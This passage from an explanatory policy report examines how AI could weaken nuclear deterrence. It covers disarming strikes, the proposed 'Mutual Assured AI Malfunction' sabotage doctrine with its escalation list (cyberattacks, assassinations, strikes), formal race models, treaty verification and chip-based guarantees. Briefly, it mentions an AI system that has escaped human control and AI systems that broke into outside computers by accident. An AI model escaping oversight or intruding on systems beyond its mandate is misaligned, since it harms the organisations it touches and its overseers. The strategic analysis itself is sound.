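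Finally, a leader would have to take the gamble. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a president who was 99 per cent sure would be accepting a 1 per cent chance of losing American cities. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war would look like, while life behind a rival in AI is much harder to imagine and might be tolerable.

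Most leaders would probably refuse, as American presidents did in the 1950s. But the decision depends on what they think will happen if they wait. A president who expected a rival to gain the same ability next year might find a 1 per cent risk more acceptable. And the rival can't safely assume that every future president will be cautious.

Fearon thinks a threatened state would have options even against an excellent missile defence, such as smuggling small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. That might restore deterrence, but someone could steal the hidden bombs or set them off by mistake. Goldstein and Salib imagine a state threatening to explode a hidden stockpile at home and cause a nuclear winter, a severe worldwide cooling. This threat is less convincing, because the cooling would come mainly from the smoke of burning cities, and an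 explosion far from cities would produce much less smoke.

### Advances a rival can and cannot see

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that deterrence could weaken dangerously for a time if AI advanced faster than threatened states could adapt, whether because progress was very fast or because governments were slow.

Winter-Levy thinks the larger windows of vulnerability would come from better analysis of existing intelligence, because a rival can see a country building new sensors but not improving its software. Suppose a satellite network takes five years to build. If the rival notices it after one year and needs another year to put up netting and decoys, its countermeasures are ready three years before the network. Suppose instead that an intelligence agency takes one year to adopt better software, and the rival learns of it three years after the agency starts. If the rival again needs a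 year to respond, its trucks are exposed for three years. Better software can't find what existing sensors don't record, so it threatens trucks under regular satellite coverage more than submarines in distant oceans.

An attacker might also try to hide construction. Pimpale suggests disguising nuclear weapons in orbit as a space data centre, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Secrecy would delay countermeasures, but the attacker would gain from it only by fighting a nuclear war, and a single spy could ruin the plan. Building openly might frighten the rival into giving way without a war, but it would give the rival time to respond.

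The threatened state can put up netting, build decoys and vary its patrols as a routine precaution, without waiting for evidence. Fearon notes that even a superintelligent system could not predict a choice a commander made by tossing a coin. It could still observe what the commander did next, so random movements work best under cover.

### Four ways deterrence could fail

Generous and colleagues describe four ways powerful AI could defeat deterrence. The one most relevant to a disarming strike is a breakthrough that prevents the United States from responding to an attack. They doubt the country could adapt its existing forces in time. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years.

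Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen to those submarines if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast starting in 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching the level planners would otherwise have expected in 2130. The Columbia class is expected to serve into the 2080s, so its designers would have prepared it for sensors about fifty years behind those it faced in 2040, before the last of the twelve boats had gone on patrol.

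This is only an illustration, and a century of research might not produce a sensor that can find a slow, deep submarine. But it shows why building more of the same submarines would be a poor response to a new way of finding them. Generous and colleagues prefer to prepare many different ways of retaliating, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

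Deterrence could also fail if the victim could not tell who had attacked. AI might help someone design a cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon that was very hard to trace. A disarming strike would be easier to trace, since satellites would show where hundreds of missiles had come from.

A third danger is that AI could make a crisis escalate in unfamiliar ways. If China were about to use a new AI-designed weapon against Taiwan, the United States would have to decide whether to strike first, without the kind of past experience that both sides can draw on in a nuclear crisis.

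The last possibility is an AI system that has escaped human control. Threats of punishment might not deter it, and it might have no territory or population to lose. That would be a serious danger, but different from the rivalry between nuclear states.

### Preparing for weapons that do not exist

Governments have to choose their nuclear forces long before they know what threats those forces will face. In the earlier example, China needed 200 warheads to have ten left after a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them, and 1,000 if the strike destroyed 99 per cent. A Chinese planner might think there is a one-in-five chance that AI will make a 99 per cent strike possible within ten years. But if the extra missiles and warheads take ten years to build, China has to order them now or accept that risk of having only two warheads left after a strike.

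American planners would then see China adding 800 warheads and could not be sure the warheads were only insurance. They might build more weapons in response, which would seem to confirm China's fears. This could happen even if the AI breakthrough never came. Pimpale expects fear of future AI to encourage larger arsenals, shorter decision times and more reliance on launch on warning before anyone finishes the projects he describes.

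Raising the alert level is especially tempting because it is quick. A state may need ten years to build new submarines but only days to send out more missile trucks, and it can plan to launch on warning if it already has the sensors. But a higher alert level immediately increases the risk of accidental war.

Fear could also lead to preventive war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the stronger power might also attack if it expected others to develop missile defences that would end its advantage.

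Pruet and colleagues think a state is less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond to a rival's advance. The danger is therefore greater if AI's military benefits arrive suddenly than if they build up gradually. Sarah Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten the period when rivals don't know what each other can do. Miles Brundage replies that racing encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage has strong reasons to hide its progress. A faster but secret race would leave rivals just as uncertain and give them less time to prepare.

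## Threatened sabotage and negotiated limits as answers to an AI lead

A country that fears what a rival's AI research might produce could try to stop it by threatening to sabotage the rival's projects or by negotiating limits that both countries observe. Sabotage is quicker to arrange but could start a war. Negotiated limits are safer if they hold, but compliance is hard to check when the dangerous advance is software.

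### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence by sabotage. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

The argument for threatened sabotage starts from superintelligence. A country that alone possessed it might invent weapons that defeated every rival's nuclear deterrent, and no rival could rely on a promise not to use them. The country might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Either way, the argument goes, other great powers would disable the project before it succeeded. If every government knew this, none would openly try for dominance.

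In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out as especially worth deterring "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research their successors without human help. They think this is the most plausible way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one.

Sabotage could take many forms. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists some possible attacks in roughly increasing order of severity:

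- Cyberattacks on data centres and on the computing runs that train new models.
- Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring criminals to cut cables.
- Repeated assassinations of leading researchers.
- Conventional missile strikes on data centres and their power supplies.
- Nuclear strikes on the same targets.
- Nuclear explosions high above the country, which would damage electronics across much of it.

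A threatened state would begin with milder attacks and escalate only if the rival carried on, so the early attacks would also serve as warnings. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke them, avoid protecting data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and eventually accept inspections. Delaney adds that a government which favoured MAIM could put its data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It could also forgo the strongest cyber security so that rivals could attack with code instead of missiles.

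### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation by forces that can survive an attack, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first and works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, therefore argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ but say MAIM should be judged on its own terms, as a way to delay a dangerous race for some years until governments can agree on something more stable.

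The ABM Treaty, under which both superpowers left most of their cities undefended, is a closer parallel to MAIM. But a nuclear attack destroys cities that the victim would otherwise have kept, whereas sabotage may destroy only the AI project. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, pointed out that a government that gave in to the threat would lose the project too.

Suppose a project is worth *W* if it succeeds, costs *C* to run, and has a probability *s* of being stopped by sabotage. Trying is worth (1 − *s*)*W* − *C*, while giving up is worth nothing. If *W* is 100 and *C* is 10, the project is worth trying unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 90 per cent. If successful sabotage also does 25 units of damage to other things the government values, that threshold falls to 72 per cent. Sabotage mild enough to avoid a war is therefore likely to be a weak deterrent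 unless it almost always works.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. That government would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and it might choose slower, safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race. But once a rival had confirmed that intention, it would have to choose between accepting defeat and escalating to the next items on the list, which are missile strikes.

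### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

RAND researchers did not find the threat of sabotage credible. As Mazarr summarises their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

An attacker might not need to hit every target. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that their owners could not easily move them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These points make threats of cyberattacks and interference with supplies believable. They make threats of missile strikes less believable, because a long-range Chinese missile flying towards a data centre in Virginia would look to American radar operators much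 like the start of a nuclear attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either country would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless, because leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They accept that this could change if AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to be better prepared than this suggests, because intelligence agencies already routinely spy on foreign AI projects and plan attacks on foreign computers.

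Delaney tried to put numbers on the question by splitting it into three claims about a case in which the United States leads:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

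Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, and the product would be 39 per cent if each were ten percentage points higher, or 15 per cent if each were ten points lower. At any of these figures, a government would be unwise to count on MAIM to restrain its rival, but it could not dismiss the chance of an attack either.

### Knowing when to attack

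The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. The deterring state has to communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to punishing anyone who crosses it. Intelligence recursion is a blurred line because AI systems take over research gradually. A country could add computing power and remove people from the work in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also cites the lack of a clear red line as a reason MAIM would not work the way nuclear deterrence has.

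Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can survive some ambiguity. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect, since there may be other reasons why nobody has tried. A state that blacks out a country also knows it has done something drastic, whereas a laboratory that hands a little more work to its AI each month might cross a rival's line without realising it.

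Whether a rival could intervene in time also depends on how long recursion takes. A rival that needed three months to notice the work and another month to act could interrupt a year-long recursion, but not one that lasted six weeks. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. On Abecassis's estimate, there might be no time for negotiation, warnings or a gradual increase in pressure.

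A rival may also have trouble seeing the work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. A country could also hide training by spreading it across many sites or building underground, though Delaney notes that this would take time and money and might let its rival catch up.

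Poor information would lead to mistaken attacks. If a rival had a 2 per cent chance of being close to a decisive lead in any given year, spies might detect this 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of other years. At those rates, a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about five times in six. Each mistaken attack would give the victim a reason to hide its next project, as Iraq hid its uranium work after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

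### A new reason to strike early

The most serious objection from Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND is that MAIM could make a crisis more dangerous. A state that completed its superintelligence might be able to block any further sabotage, so its rival would have to act before then. The leading state would know this and have reason to hurry, hide its work or attack the rival's cyber forces. The RAND team warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other with something close to paranoia.

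This is the same danger as in the commitment model of preventive war, except that neither side would know how much time it had. The usual remedy for exposed nuclear forces is to protect them, so that nobody has to hurry. A government that followed MAIM could not protect its AI projects in the same way without undermining the system, and its rivals might treat the protection as a provocation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence. They argue that if a rival seemed about to gain complete dominance, frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy. Some, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they had no hope of catching up. Discussing red lines and starting with mild attacks would then be safer than improvising.

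The fear would remain without the doctrine, but adopting it could add to the danger, because a government that has publicly promised to attack may feel obliged to do so on weak evidence. Following the advice to leave data centres exposed would also make an early attack easier. Private talks about what would alarm each government seem worth having even without a policy of sabotage.

It is also unclear whether anyone will gain the kind of lead MAIM is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, but Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could turn those months into an unbridgeable gap. Much of the argument over MAIM depends on this forecast, and the case for sabotage is much weaker if progress is fast but rivals can still keep up.

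### The "suicide region"

The economist David Tan has used a formal model, first circulated in December 2025, to argue that an AI race lacks the restraint found in a nuclear standoff. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two countries deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. The prize is worth *V*, and deploying costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss of *D*, whoever deployed it. *S* is the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second. The expected results are

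first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Coming first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose the AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe, deploying it has a cost of 1, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each country, and the country that comes second gets no prize. Each country would rather come first than second if the prize exceeds 1.25, but deploying the AI is better than leaving it unused only if the prize exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 10, for example, the winner can expect to lose 13 and the other country 20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, yet each would rather be first than second. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 200 widens the region,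 because it raises the upper threshold to 51.25 and doesn't change the lower one.

In the nuclear version, by contrast, if both sides can retaliate, a country that does not attack can expect peace, which Tan values at zero. Only a country that attacks and fails to disarm its enemy then suffers retaliation, so the damage from retaliation no longer cancels out. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 26.25, and a more destructive nuclear war would raise that threshold.

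The model makes the strong assumption that the winner dominates completely and the loser keeps almost nothing (*S* close to zero). *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would bring such domination. A loser that still had missile submarines at sea would keep its independence and might later copy or steal the winner's AI. But relaxing the assumption a little does not change the result much. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the prize, the lower threshold would rise only from 1.25 to about 3.1. The loser would have to keep about 49 per cent for the region to close.

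The model also assumes that a country cannot prevent the catastrophe by holding back, because its rival will deploy anyway. This assumption is at least as important. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a more hopeful result by starting before the race begins. In that model, two countries can both hold back for good if the expected harm from the catastrophe exceeds the benefit of going first.

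A penalty that falls only on the country that deploys would not cancel out. In the example, a guaranteed penalty of 20 would raise the lower threshold to 26.25 and close the region. Sabotage could in principle be such a penalty, but it would have to be both reliable and very damaging, and MAIM's critics doubt that it can be.

Tan also shows how mutual distrust makes the race worse. If each country thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, going first seems to cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. In this example, that is enough to make a country deploy an AI that is worth nothing to it, just to stop its rival from going first.

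### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its society harder to damage, for example by protecting power grids, dispersing data centres and preparing to work with failing equipment. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to be enough, so most of the safety has to come from resilience.

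*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Data centres that could survive an attack would make striking first less attractive, as protected bombers do.

The comparison is flawed because a protected AI project might get better at disarming the enemy each month, whereas a protected bomber force lets its owner retaliate but does not improve in this way. If China believed that an American project was about to make Chinese submarines visible, shelters around the data centres would make China more worried. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, with fast gains in some fields and slow ones in others. Discoveries would still need testing and manufacture, so no country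 would gain complete dominance all at once. The delays in building and adopting new weapons support him, and if he is right, resilience is clearly the better policy. If he is wrong, resilience would protect the project that rivals most feared.

### What New START counted

Agreed limits could reduce the fear behind both policies. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone scores 4 and its rival scores 0. The paper argues that racing is much less attractive than these scores imply. If racing alone scored less than 3, two countries that trusted each other to hold back would both do so. But a country that expected its rival to race would still race, so each would need a way to check that the other was holding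 back.

The New START treaty, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, even though it could carry many more. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, shorter-range nuclear weapons or missile defences, and China was not a party to it.

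The two governments exchanged lists of their forces twice a year, gave each missile an identifying number and notified each other when missiles moved. They also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, and on up to ten of them they could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. If one missile in ten had carried too many warheads, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and twenty checks an 88 per cent chance. A small amount of cheating might have gone unnoticed, but cheating on a scale that mattered would have risked detection.

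Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, though it said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty ended. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing before the treaty expired in February 2026.

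The expiry therefore removed the legal limits and any chance of restarting the inspections, which had already stopped. Both countries can now put more warheads on existing missiles, which is much quicker than building new missiles. That would be a natural way to insure against an AI-driven advance in missile defence. Without inspections, each side would have to use satellites and spies to estimate how many warheads the other had added, and cautious planners would probably guess high.

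### Why limits on AI are harder

A country that leads in a technology has little reason to give up its advantage, and a country that is behind does not want to make its weakness permanent. This happened when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles with multiple warheads. In 1970 the United States, which had already tested them, offered a ban on testing and deployment with inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which still needed tests, proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have allowed testing to continue. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit multiple warheads. A few years later the Soviet Union had them too, and Americans worried that their own missile silos were vulnerable.

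An AI lead creates the same difficulty with less time to resolve it. If negotiations last four years and the technology changes completely every two, the agreement may limit something that no longer matters. The leading side may also expect to gain a decisive advantage before the talks end.

Verification is harder still. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and existing tests of its abilities are often imprecise. A missile needs a silo, a truck or a submarine, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy. The same chips can forecast the weather or search satellite images for missile trucks. To confirm that a country was not using them to find trucks, an inspector would have to learn a good deal about its intelligence work, and a government that knew exactly how a rival's software recognised its trucks could easily disguise them.

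Tan expects even perfect monitoring to have mixed effects. A country that saw its rival was years from success could slow down and work on safety, but a country that was behind and saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore thinks verification would work best alongside a promise to share the benefits.

### Assurances built into chips

One proposal is to use the chips to provide the evidence. In *Part III* of a study for ARIA, a British government research agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could produce verifiable records of how the chip had been used and enforce rules on its later use. Aarne and Petrie's list of possible uses includes guarantees about the balance of power and each country's sovereignty.

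For nuclear deterrence, such a guarantee would have to show that nobody was using a data centre to develop ways to find submarines or disable command networks. Delaney mentions a related idea, in which the United States would train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same restriction. He thinks American leaders might be unwilling to bind themselves so firmly.

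Rivals would first have to trust the device. Existing security chips might contain deliberate weaknesses, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of putting such weaknesses into two encryption standards. The two sides could design a new device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each could make its own processor, and the chip would lock itself whenever the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, which would be tolerable.

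Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they tested one in every thousand finished chips, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. For a batch of 100, the chance would be less than 10 per cent. This rate of testing may be enough to prevent secret large-scale training, which takes many chips. It would protect much less well against theft, because a single compromised chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

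Several parts of the proposal remain unsolved:

- Physical protection against tampering is a less mature science than encryption, and existing methods may not stop a determined government.
- Countries already own large numbers of AI chips without these devices. They would have to register them, and inspectors would have to look for hidden stocks and secret factories.
- Governments would have to agree which chips were powerful enough to matter, and revise the threshold as software improved.
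- Somebody would have to write a rule that separated forbidden research from similar civilian work. Software that follows whales through underwater sound has a lot in common with software that follows submarines.

The missing rule is probably the hardest of these problems for nuclear deterrence. Proving that a chip ran a particular program is much easier than proving that nobody will use the results to find a submarine. The devices look better suited to verifying simpler promises, such as a limit on the computing power used in one training run. Such a limit would slow the most powerful projects, including many that have nothing to do with weapons.

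### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries have so far agreed on much less. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement, with no inspections or penalty for breaking it. It also didn't cover how AI could influence a launch decision before the final order, for example by summarising intelligence.

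Neither country gives up much by making the statement, since both have good reasons to want humans to make the decision anyway. Other nuclear powers have given similar assurances, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep to such a rule under pressure.

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names may reflect a disagreement about whether superintelligence is the problem.

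The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves little. AI systems had already broken into outside organisations' computers by accident that year. If an American system did the same to a Chinese military network, a prompt explanation might persuade Chinese officials that it was not the start of an attack. They might doubt the explanation, though, because a government carrying out deliberate sabotage would also have every reason to claim it was an accident. A policy like MAIM, in which hidden cyberattacks are the normal first step, would make the channel much less useful.

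Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, later reported a November understanding between the two countries on military decisions.

| Date | Subject | How the governments recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of a meeting between the presidents |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI | Separate announcements that named the dialogue differently |
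| November 2026 | An understanding on military decisions | Bessent's spoken account, with no written statement |

None of these is a treaty, and none limits what either country may build. Bessent's report carries the least weight because without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which decisions the understanding covers. The understanding might repeat the 2024 statement on nuclear launch, or extend it to conventional attacks on warning radars and command networks, which would be a much larger commitment.
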